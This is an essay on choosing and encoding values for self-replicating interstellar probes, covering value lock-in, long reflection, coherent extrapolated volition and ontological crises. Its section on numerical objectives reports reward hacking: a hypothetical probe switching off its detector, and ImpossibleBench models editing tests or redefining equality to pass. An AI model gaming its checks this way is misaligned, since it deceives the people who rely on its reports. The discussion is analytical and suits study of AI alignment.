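A rule such as "never leave the home galaxy" has to hold for billions of years. The oldest human institutions are a few thousand years old at most, and their aims have changed many times. Before the makers choose values for the probes, they need to know whether any machine could keep the same values for that long, and whether the makers should want it to.

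### How long values could last

The fullest argument that values could last comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. With AGI, they argue, people could build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The values could be quite detailed, such as keeping decisions democratic or honouring a particular religion. The argument has three steps:

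1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of values without losing any of it, and copies in many places protect it against local accidents.
2. AGI systems that share those values can do all the institution's work, so it no longer depends on people, who age, die and want other things.
3. If the institution has uncontested military and economic power, it can stop anyone from overthrowing it.

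They consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second, because nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and because a system that keeps learning might start to pursue something else. But they think an easier version of alignment would be enough, because the systems would need only human-level ability and wouldn't have to outcompete unaligned AI, which a dominant institution could forbid.

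Keeping values fixed for millions of years on Earth is the easiest case, because a society willing to give up growth and new technology would meet few situations its founders hadn't considered. Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that values could be kept fixed for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere.

They claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or good. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would come to similar views after enough thought. Lock-in could protect basic rights, or it could make a terrible mistake permanent.

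Self-replicating probes would meet some of these conditions more easily than others. The first probe to reach an empty star system has no rivals there, so it is dominant until another fleet or an alien civilisation arrives. Keeping its goals stable is harder. Finnveden and colleagues propose that trusted systems check the others for drift, but at a distant star the only checkers are probes of the same family.

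The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values are so easy to fix. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, yet it rots. This is a good argument against relying on immortality alone, but Finnveden and colleagues rely on more than that, and most of Hanson's examples are organisations made up of people, whom their scheme would replace. His point about software is harder to dismiss, because their institution would run on it and nobody has run such a scheme for even a decade.

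### Keeping today's values

The best argument for fixing the makers' present values is that otherwise something else will change them, possibly for the worse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill observes that declining to lock in your values can seem morally reckless. A liberal would not want to risk a fascist takeover later, and a fascist would feel the same about liberal democracy. Makers who care about the inhabitants of other planets might hesitate to let the thousandth generation of probes decide whether those inhabitants matter.

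The usual reply is that earlier generations would have fixed values we now reject. If a slave-owning society had launched probes with its values fixed, they would still be spreading those values. A review of MacAskill's book for the Institute for the Future argues that, given the history of slavery, genocide and the subjugation of women, we are very probably making serious moral mistakes now without recognising them.

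Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, people who choose the next generation's values may remove one of the main sources of moral improvement. A probe that copies its own goal into its offspring would do the same each time it replicates.

A designer could fix a few prohibitions and leave the rest open. If a prohibition such as "build nothing in a system that has life" turns out to be mistaken, the main loss is whatever the probes could have built there, whereas they would carry out a mistaken positive goal at every star they reach. This is a reason to fix prohibitions more firmly than the mission, although even a prohibition can do harm, for instance by stopping a probe from helping someone.

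### Fixing only a way of deciding

The makers could instead fix a procedure for working out what to value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can change only through a few processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill's version is the *long reflection*, a safe and stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people would work out what a good society looks like before doing anything irreversible, which for him includes spreading across the stars. Technical versions include storing minds for the probes to consult and *coherent extrapolated volition*, which means acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

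A probe would need more abilities to follow a procedure for working out what is good than to follow fixed values. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe in any way physics allows but can't do its own moral reasoning. People can tell it to follow a particular moral theory, but not to do whatever is good. A probe with fixed values is like this genie. To follow a procedure, it would have to reason about ethics itself or take advice from someone who can.

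To take advice, the machines would probably have to wait for signals from home. In MacAskill's essay, the spacecraft build an array of radio telescopes at their destination to receive further instructions. The reflection then happens in one place, but this works only if somebody at home is still transmitting and the probes still follow instructions. If every settlement reflects for itself, the project can survive the loss of home, but the settlements may reach different conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues think that separated settlements could carry an agreed method for resolving such differences when they meet.

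The main objection is that no procedure is neutral, because somebody has to decide who takes part, how to count their views and when to stop. MacAskill accepts this and describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks this first lock-in is itself dangerous, because any central power strong enough to protect a long reflection could end up fixing its own values. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past.

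Another of MacAskill's ideas, "lock-in escape velocity", strengthens Hanson's objection. In it, a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. A government with self-replicating probes might not need the extra decades, because its values could outlast it if it launched a fleet in its first ten years.

### Leaving the descendants free to change

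If descendants can change their values, some lineages might correct a mistake made at launch, and the variety among them would make it less likely that they all go wrong in the same way. Hanson prefers the risks of competition to those of control. He suspects that many people favour control because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in a competition.

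MacAskill replies that having more children or growing faster doesn't make a society morally better. The same is true of a probe that makes more copies of itself. The variants that make the most copies will become common whether or not anyone would approve of them, and probes that are free to change can get worse.

Even if values are left open, other things can still become fixed. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of independent groups that send out colonising waves in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate them all. They count this as lock-in because their definition requires only that the range of likely futures shrinks sharply at some point. MacAskill adds that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settles them first could then keep them indefinitely, even if people's values later changed.

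Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, gives a reason to expect values to diverge once settlements are far apart. He cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on how long messages and armies took to cross the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government could govern up to about six light-months from its centre. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, more than eight times as far. A home government could still send the settlers instructions, but it would have little means of enforcing them.

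MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that the comparison relies on three contentious claims: that society is fairly malleable today, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to rigidity. For societies on Earth, the third claim rests on few historical cases. It is more plausible for a frontier of self-copying machines, because the people who launched them would struggle to dislodge them.

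### Sending nothing yet

Some writers oppose launching such machines at all. A 2013 Centauri Dreams essay by the former American diplomat Michael Michaud ends by warning anyone designing an intelligent probe, "Above all, do not give those machines the ability to reproduce themselves." Michaud cites an argument by William Newman and Carl Sagan that wise civilisations would never build self-reproducing probes, because the probes would threaten their builders as well as everyone they met.

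Gottlieb offers a way to weigh the decision, which he takes from David Althaus. Let *G* be the total good that a future in space would probably contain and *B* the total bad, and let *n* be the amount of good needed to outweigh one unit of bad. The future is worth having if

*G*/*B* > *n*.

You can find your own *n* by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. If you would create that world only if it had at least 10,000 happy people, your *n* is about 100. People with a high *n* could reject expansion even if they expected far more happiness than suffering.

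Gottlieb sees the main benefit as insurance against a single catastrophe, which Ivliev also claims for backups. He weighs this against six dangers raised by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, including wars between settlements, totalitarian rule and descendants so different that they are in effect aliens. He favors settlement, though without much confidence, and notes that his argument doesn't require starting now. People could wait until they are wiser and the technology is better.

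However, Gottlieb is writing about self-sustaining colonies. A fleet of probes with no passengers or archive protects no one, so his case for expansion gives little support to a survey or to machines that only gather resources.

A decision to wait binds only the people who make it. To stop everyone else from launching, somebody would need authority over every launch site, which is the sort of central power Hanson fears. Finnveden and colleagues list unauthorised space travel among the few things that a dominant institution would have to prevent. Waiting also means losing time and opportunities. Banning probes might not be enough either, because a colony that founds other colonies is also a self-reproducing machine, as a reader of Michaud's essay pointed out.

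### A comparison with made-up numbers

A small example shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the makers' present values are badly wrong. Score a good outcome as +100, a bad one as −100 and no launch as 0. Then suppose that:

- with **fixed values**, the chance of a bad outcome is *p*;
- with a **fixed procedure**, reflection corrects bad values 70 per cent of the time but spoils good ones 10 per cent of the time, so the chance of a bad outcome is 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*);
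- with **free change**, the starting values fade away and the chance of a bad outcome is 40 per cent whatever they were.

If the chance of a bad outcome is *q*, the expected score is 100 − 200*q*.

| Chance that present values are badly wrong | Fixed values | Fixed procedure | Free change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 78 | 20 |
| 30% | 40 | 68 | 20 |
| 60% | −20 | 56 | 20 |

Fixed values do best only when *p* is below 12.5 per cent, so the makers must be more than 87.5 per cent sure that their values aren't badly wrong. Above 40 per cent, even free change beats fixed values. These thresholds depend on the invented figures for reflection and free change. If reflection spoiled good values 30 per cent of the time, fixed values would beat the procedure whenever *p* was below 30 per cent.

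Suppose that a bad outcome is ten times as bad as a good one is good, so it scores −1,000. The order of the three launch options stays the same, because each score still depends only on the chance of a bad outcome. But launching is now better than staying at home only if that chance is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. At a *p* of 30 per cent, the fixed procedure has a 16 per cent chance of a bad outcome and scores −76, so the makers should send nothing. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about launching if they differ on how much good it takes to make up for a bad outcome.

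### Would careful thinkers agree?

How often reflection succeeds depends partly on which view is right in *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks. If careful reasoners could discover these facts, people who started from different views might end up agreeing, as mathematicians usually do. A fixed procedure would then lose little besides time, and it wouldn't matter much who did the reflecting.

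Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would be weaker if all institutions that did enough philosophy ended up behaving in much the same way. People could then lock in a wide variety of values only by refusing to follow certain lines of thought.

If careful reasoners would not agree, the result depends on who is chosen to reflect. Suppose the makers could appoint any of ten groups, and each would reach a different view and consider the other nine badly wrong. More thought would not resolve the disagreement. By choosing the group, the makers would be choosing the probes' values, perhaps without realising it.

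Moral realism doesn't guarantee agreement. Reasoners might fail to find the moral facts, or a machine might know what is right and have no motive to do it. People might also agree without any moral facts, because they share evolved feelings such as sympathy. In that case the makers could safely let almost any group of thoughtful humans do the reflecting, but not necessarily a machine.

The makers could look for evidence about convergence before launch. Finnveden and colleagues propose checking for drift by giving several copies of an AI system the same arguments in different orders. If the copies' judgements depend on the order, something irrelevant is influencing them. The makers could run the same test on people from different traditions. Persistent disagreement would count strongly against convergence, while agreement between copies would mean less, since they share a design. Some starting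 points may also rule out change. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher and also chooses to keep wanting to, so further reflection is unlikely to undo either choice.

### Other people on Earth

Without convergence, the makers have no obvious right to choose for everyone. A launch uses up places that other people might want to settle or leave alone. MacAskill considers several ways of sharing out star systems. Letting the first to arrive keep them would favor whoever is most powerful when expansion begins, and an auction would favor whoever is richest. A principled scheme could be fairer but could also be misguided, and its effects would last just as long.

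Baum and Owe suggest a compromise between people who want to preserve what exists and those who want to turn matter into something better. It would keep Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and allow the rest of the reachable universe to be rebuilt for the greatest moral value. Neither side would give up much. Putting even the whole Milky Way off limits would exclude only one of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. But the compromise would not satisfy anyone who thinks the whole cosmos should be left as it is. Baum and Owe doubt that view, since they think a living planet is clearly worth more than a dead one. They also leave open what the rest should be optimised for, the question on which the makers and everyone else are most likely to disagree.

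*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people should manage the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions rather than creating radically new ones. For probes, that might mean requiring public consent before a launch. That approach would be much harder to apply at a distant star, where nobody from home could vote out whoever was in charge.

### Life that the probes may meet

In *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, Cooper (2014) holds that people must take responsibility for what their probes do, good or bad. Michaud describes how hard that may be. A pre-industrial society sends out no radio signals, so its planet might look uninhabited until the probe arrives. Even then, the probe's instruments might fail to recognise unfamiliar life. If the probe wrongly reported that the planet was lifeless, a colonising mission might follow. Michaud suggests extending the rules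 that protect planets in our solar system from contamination, so that a probe would neither land on a world that might have life nor enter its atmosphere.

Replication makes small error rates matter. Suppose one star in a thousand has a living world, and the probes fail to detect life on one in a hundred of those worlds. Across the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, they would mistake 2.5 million living worlds for dead ones. The risk is greater for missions that spread life. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* says the senders need to know whether a system already has life before they seed it.

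Writers disagree about whether microbes matter in themselves. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has claimed that they have as much intrinsic worth as any other species. Gottlieb replies that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, so microbes matter for their usefulness and scientific interest, which may justify a delay but not a permanent ban. He may be right about the microbes themselves, but he also counts the welfare of beings who don't yet exist. Microbes may have conscious descendants over a billion years, so destroying them could be a serious loss on his own terms.

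### The probes themselves

Gottlieb's test also applies to machines. If a probe is conscious, it can be better or worse off, and its makers owe it some consideration. Nobody knows whether such a machine would be conscious, but even a small chance is important because Ellery's fleet would eventually have 424 billion members. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected number of conscious probes is about 4.2 billion, roughly half the number of people alive today.

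How firmly the makers should fix the probes' values depends partly on whether doing so would harm the probes. Finnveden and colleagues admit that some of their methods for keeping goals stable, such as frequently resetting a mind to an earlier version, would have severe ethical problems if used on humans. They think it might be possible to design AI systems that these methods don't harm, but they don't try to settle the matter. The makers could also design the probes to like their work, so that fixed values never frustrate them. But MacAskill describes a dictatorship whose citizens support it because they were designed to, and most people would not think their contentment made it acceptable.

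If the probes have a claim to revise their own goals, it may conflict with the claims of any life they meet, which would be safer if the probes' prohibitions never changed. MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Building probes that feel nothing would avoid the conflict, but there is no agreed test for whether a probe feels anything.

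## Writing the goal in a form a machine can follow

Suppose the makers have settled on their values and want the probes to "survey every star system and do not disturb life". Most people would roughly understand this instruction, but a probe above an unfamiliar planet needs definitions of life and disturbance, and a rule for what to do if the survey itself would disturb life. If it sends a question home, the answer may take decades or centuries to arrive.

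The makers could supply the missing detail in four main forms.

| Form | What the probe carries | How it decides a new case | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A list of commands and prohibitions | It looks for a rule that fits | No rule fits, or two rules conflict |
| Numerical objective | A formula that scores outcomes | It picks the action with the highest expected score | Some action scores well without doing what the makers wanted |
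| Values learned from examples | A network trained on cases that people have judged | It goes by resemblance to those cases | The new case resembles the wrong ones |
| Stored judge | A human or artificial mind in storage | It starts the mind afresh, describes the case and asks for a ruling | The description misleads the judge, or the judge has no settled view |

A probe could combine them, for instance by following rules in its everyday work and waking a judge for hard cases.

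### How much the probe has to decide

Andreas Hein, who directs the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter classify interstellar probes by what their onboard AI must do. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes one of their types, the "Explorer", as having a specific mission and highly specified goals. Astronomers would have studied its target before launch, so its makers could write detailed objectives. The probe would still have to deal with broken equipment and surprises, and decide which of its sub-probes' needs come first.

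A "Philosopher" works out its strategy when it arrives and designs whatever it needs. In Baxter's story "Star Call", a probe uses local material to build a power station at Alpha Centauri. Later ships can slow down against the station's beam instead of bringing fuel for braking.

A self-replicating survey might begin as an Explorer mission, but it wouldn't stay one. Its makers can study the nearest star through telescopes and plan for what they see, but nobody will have planned for the millionth system, where a probe has to find ore, adapt its factory to it and judge whether anything there is alive. As the mission becomes more open, the probe makes more of these judgements alone, and the form in which it carries its goal matters more. Centauri Dreams raises the further concern that a machine able to improve itself might change in ways that endanger the mission or its makers.

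### Fixed rules

Rules are easy to read, copy and check. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), developers can build an AI agent with norms that prevent it from running a red light, whereas a human driver can still choose to run one. But engineers design traffic lights to be easy to recognise. A rule about life on other planets would be harder to follow, because a machine may not recognise that life.

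A designer might write "stay away from any planet with oxygen in its air", because living things produce most of the oxygen in ours. But the Earth had life for at least a billion years before its air held much oxygen, so this rule would have let a probe land among microbes then. It would also keep probes away from some dead planets, since starlight can split water vapour and leave oxygen behind. The designer could add other chemical signs to the rule, but they would all be based on life from the one living planet that anyone has studied.

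"Disturbance" is no easier to define. A ban on landing wouldn't stop a probe from mining an asteroid and sending debris towards an inhabited planet. Even a radar pulse has a physical effect, so a ban on all physical effects would rule out the mission.

The two halves of the instruction can also conflict. If surveying takes priority, the probe will disturb life whenever the survey requires it. If the prohibition takes priority and allows no risk, the probe may never enter a system, since it can't confirm that a place is lifeless without going there. The makers need to set a tolerable risk and a default rule for cases that the list doesn't cover. If the probe may do anything that no rule forbids, gaps in the list lead to damage. Allowing only what a rule permits seems better for a machine that nobody can supervise, because the gaps then leave holes in the survey, which a later probe could fill.

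NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which proposed a self-replicating factory on the Moon, considered giving such machines built-in "commandments". It concluded that nobody could guarantee good behaviour this way, although people might be able to teach the machines standards.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection, arguing that moral commandments make sense only to a listener who already has human feelings and common sense. A person who hears "do not disturb life" knows without being told that scaring a bird is less serious than boiling an ocean. Yudkowsky adds that even if ten commandments were transferred perfectly to a machine, it would ignore the hundreds of other things people care about.

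### A numerical objective

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number. For each action, the machine estimates how likely each outcome is, multiplies that probability by the outcome's number and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Unlike a list of rules, this method always selects an action, even in a case that nobody foresaw. It can also weigh a small risk against a large gain.

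For the survey, say that studying a system from orbit scores 0.6 and that landing as well raises this to 1. Disturbing a living world costs *w*. If the probe thinks there is a probability *p* of life where it would land, and landing would certainly disturb it, then landing is worthwhile when

*pw* < 0.4.

The probe's behavior depends on *w*, and nobody knows how to choose it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one star in a thousand has a living world. With no other information, *p* is 0.001 and the probe lands whenever *w* is below 400. If *w* were 300, it would land everywhere without checking and disturb all 250 million living worlds in the Milky Way. If *w* were 500, it would land once its estimate of the chance of life fell below 1 in 1,250, which might take only a quick look. If *w* were a million, the estimate would have to fall below 1 in 2.5 million, and the probe might never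 land.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks this difficulty is general. He points out that even someone buying an ordinary product weighs its price, safety, looks, reliability and much else. Nobody can say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether such scores should be added together. People also can't put many of their values in the formula because they aren't aware of using them.

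The formula also needs quantities that a probe can measure. If the penalty counts the living things that the probe *detects* itself disturbing, the probe scores best by turning its detector off. If the penalty counts each year of disturbance, a thousand years of careful observation could be penalised a thousand times as heavily as sterilising the planet in the first year. Both actions score well but defeat the purpose of the penalty, which AI researchers call *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

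Present-day AI does this too. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini took tasks in which an AI model must write or repair code until it passes automatic tests, and changed the tests to contradict the written description of the task. A model could then pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated. On a set of real software bugs, with one test changed slightly in each, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Some models edited the tests or wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer. Others redefined "equal" so that every comparison came out true.

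These tasks were impossible by design, so the figure doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. It does show that a capable system can meet the measure of success at the expense of what it was meant to measure, even when given a plain description of the task. A programmer can catch this by reading the code afterwards, but the makers of a probe may only ever see its reports.

One remedy is to define the objective over states of the world instead of a reward signal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes machines that maximise a reward, which may take control of the signal, from machines whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. A probe whose utility function assigned value to the living things themselves would gain nothing by turning off its detector. But its makers would have to define "living things" inside the probe's model of the world.

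### Values learned from examples

If the makers can't define life or disturbance, they could have people judge thousands of cases, then train the machine's network until its answers match those judgments. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual reason for this approach: "beneficial behavior" is so hard to define concretely that designers need machines that reliably learn what to value. This is close to what the NASA engineers meant by teaching standards.

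A trained network can pick up distinctions that people use but can't put into words. For example, it might learn that photographing a forest from orbit is acceptable and that drilling through a coral reef isn't, without anyone writing a definition of harm. Heylighen is fairly optimistic about this, arguing that language models absorb human values along with facts because the people who wrote the training text mostly shared ordinary moral views. He says a model asked for a better way to make paperclips won't suggest using human bodies, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

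But a network may learn something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. All the examples of life would come from Earth, where living things contain carbon and water, so the network could learn to look for those. If nearly all the examples of disturbance involve touching something, the network could classify heating a lake from orbit as harmless. More examples from Earth wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the learned rule and the intended one nearly always give the same answer there.

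A machine's answers to questions may also be a poor guide to what it will do. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) presented four AI models with the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two. The full benchmark has 4,335 tasks, each forcing a choice between values, in 394 simulated settings. A probe's AI might be more consistent than these present-day models, but makers who had only asked it about alien microbes would not know how it would treat them.

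When surveying conflicts with leaving life alone, the network would reproduce whatever compromise its trainers usually chose. If the trainers came from space agencies, they might accept a little contamination to get a good sample. The makers would have fixed this compromise for every future probe, perhaps without noticing, because no line in the program specifies it.

### A stored judge

Writing preserves only a small part of what its author thought. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which doesn't record enough for us to work out what its writers would have said about dilemmas created by new technology. They suggest storing a mind instead, so that people or machines can ask it new questions later.

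The mind might be a *whole-brain emulation*, a working software copy of a particular person's brain, if anyone learns how to make one. Otherwise it could be an AI that discusses odd cases with the makers at length before launch, until it understands what they mean by "life". The makers could also store a lot of information about themselves to help the AI predict their views on cases they never discussed.

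When a probe met a hard case, it would start a new copy of the judge from the stored original, give it the facts, ask for a ruling and then shut it down. Each copy would start exactly as the makers left it, so earlier missions could not have changed its values.

Suppose a probe finds a film of chemicals on a moon. The film grows and repairs itself but doesn't reproduce. No rule covers it, and it doesn't closely resemble anything in the training examples. A judge could ask for more measurements, consider why the makers wanted to protect life, and suggest taking a sample from a patch that is already breaking up. This is a large advantage over the other forms, which can't consider the purpose behind the instruction unless the makers build in a way to do so.

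The weak point is the briefing, because the judge knows nothing about the moon except what the probe tells it. Its ruling may depend on whether the summary mentions the self-repair or the missing reproduction first. Finnveden and colleagues would use their test for drift here too, giving different summaries to several copies, which could also advise on what to tell the others. A copy that knew less could check the final ruling against a short account of the reasons, in case the ruling broke a rule that the makers never wanted broken. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so this copy should object only if it is very sure.

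If the copies still disagree, the institution can choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. For the survey, that would mean leaving the moon alone and recording its location.

A judge also can't supply an opinion that the makers didn't have. If they never decided whether a self-repairing film deserves protection, the judge would have to set a new policy for them, and judges at different stars might set different ones. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour a central interpreter for complex goals, so that everyone follows the same ruling, though they recognise that the speed of light limits this across interstellar distances. With human emulations, copies of one person could also end up competing, each for its own happiness, because people partly want things for themselves.

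The number of judges could also be very large. If probes met a hard case at one star in a thousand and woke five copies to judge each one, the Milky Way survey would start and stop 1.25 billion minds. Makers who think those minds can suffer would have to count this among the survey's harms.

### Asking what people would want

If the makers do not trust any single judge or their own present opinions, they could use coherent extrapolated volition, one of the procedures mentioned earlier. As Tarleton explains in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), they would then not have to program any particular moral theory into the machine. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's essay of the same name.

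Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, which is to have the box with the diamond. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out what someone would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. A machine following coherent extrapolated volition would do this for all of humanity. It would also work out what people would want if they had developed further together, and it would act only where their wishes agree.

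Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust the result:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the answer is. If people's extrapolated view of the chemical film could go either way, the spread is high.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. People might regret sampling the film, and also regret leaving it alone.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the answer to people as they are now.

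Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. Preventing something should need less agreement than making something specific happen, and the gap should grow as the predicted future selves become more distant from people today. If those distant selves valued something for reasons that nobody today could follow, that might justify protecting it but not filling the world with it. When the answer becomes too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

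That fits "do not disturb life" fairly well. A probe could treat a plausible future objection as enough reason to stay away, even if it couldn't predict exactly what people would object to. It couldn't consult a programmer, but little would be lost if it left one moon unsampled.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main objections. The first is that the procedure is extremely hard to build. Yudkowsky called building it by ordinary programming "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He assumed that a generally intelligent AI would do the extrapolating, perhaps from complete readouts of people's brains. A probe would have to carry models of billions of people, or its makers would have to finish the calculation at home and send only the answer. They would still have to write that answer in one of the four forms.

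The other objection is that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky replies that if humanity's wishes don't cohere, the attempt should shut down, failing visibly and harmlessly. This works better for the prohibition than for the survey. The probe can leave the film alone if people can't agree on whether to disturb it, but the procedure provides no mission if they can't agree on whether to send probes at all, or what for.

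The programmers also have more influence than the idea suggests, because they have to choose the first definition of "what people would want", and Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final answers. He also decided, two days after writing the first version, that it was obsolete because he had confused a procedure for asking what people want with a description of a society they would enjoy living in. He downgraded his rules about agreement to possible extras and said he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

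### When a better theory has no place for the goal

All four forms use concepts, and a probe's concepts may change. A machine's *ontology* is the set of things and states in its model of the world. The makers define the goal in terms of one ontology. If the probe later adopts a better one, the old definition may no longer refer to anything clear. This problem is called an *ontological crisis*.

For example, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It now needs a way to decide which quantum states count as the right temperature.

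This has happened to people's theories as well. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. A machine built then to "release no phlogiston" would presumably avoid burning anything today. But the chemists also thought that rusting metal and breathing animals released phlogiston, so it isn't obvious whether the machine should prevent rusting and breathing too. Over ten thousand years, "life" could easily turn out to be a concept like phlogiston.

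De Blanc's proposed solution is to translate the goal. Let *U*₀ be the utility function for states of the old model. For each state *s* of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *r*. The translated utility function is then

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) *U*₀(*r*), summed over all the old states *r*.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. If you translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates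 another, and uses a program to search for the maps with the smallest total.

His test case is a machine in a corridor. Its goal is to stand at the right end, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model of the corridor has four cells, but it then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second cell with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the middle cell almost evenly between those two old cells. After this translation, the right end scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, so the machine goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

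This goal was easy to translate because the machine's sensors can distinguish the right end from everything else. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new middle cell a score of about 0.5 and the fourth cell a score of 1. The machine would then go to the fourth cell, which may or may not be what its makers intended. "Life" is probably more like an interior cell than the right end. A bacterium would still count as alive and a rock still wouldn't, but the chemical film might be scored as half alive, and a rule against disturbing life doesn't specify how to treat something half alive.

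De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the machine's sensors and possible actions never change, but a self-replicating probe may build better instruments every few generations.

The makers could avoid the crisis by never letting the probe change its ontology, but it would then have to describe everything it found in outdated terms. They could also define the goal by sensor readings, which keep their meaning when theories change. De Blanc rejects this because the makers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. The probe could again meet its goal by turning off its detector. A stored judge may cope better, since people reinterpret their goals whenever they learn something important. But nobody knows in detail how people do this, and de Blanc recommends studying it.

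### Whether the goal can be a separate file

If the goal were kept in a small protected file, apart from everything the probe learns, the probe could update its knowledge freely without changing the goal. Finnveden and colleagues think such a design may be possible, but they point out that humans seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought.

Heylighen argues that no intelligent system can cleanly separate its values from its judgment of what is relevant. Any real situation allows too many sequences of events to consider. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer with a choice of 10,000 words at each position has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A machine therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen says that values determine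 what is relevant. An animal's senses already pick out food and danger, so it doesn't build a neutral picture of the world before working out what it wants. He thinks language models learn relevance and values together from human text.

Heylighen concludes that Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* doesn't apply to them. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Heylighen also thinks that the number of possibilities makes both a single-minded maximiser and instrumental convergence unrealistic.

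Chess is a problem for this argument. Programs that play better than any human don't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences. They learn or calculate which moves deserve attention, while a few separate lines of code define winning. A programmer could change those lines to reward losing, retrain the program and get an expert at losing. So a machine can still pursue a separately stated goal very effectively, even though it can't find the perfect plan among so many possibilities. Values absorbed from text are also hard to rely on, since GPT-5 had learned from a great deal of human writing and still cheated in *ImpossibleBench*. Heylighen's reassurance doesn't extend to self-replicating probes. He warns against letting AI agents replicate, because selection could then give them values that conflict with ours.

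For an instruction like "do not disturb life", however, he seems to be partly right. The rules of chess define checkmate completely, and they don't change when a program learns more. But the file on the probe contains only the word "life". Its meaning depends on the network that interprets it, so two probes with identical files and different networks could have different goals.

This weakens Ellery's suggestion of keeping the control system in read-only memory. If the makers lock only the file, the probe's goal can still change as it learns. If they also lock the network, the probe can't learn that the film on the moon is alive. They could lock one copy of the network to serve as a judge and let another copy learn and do the work, but the locked copy would then have to evaluate discoveries it had no concepts for.

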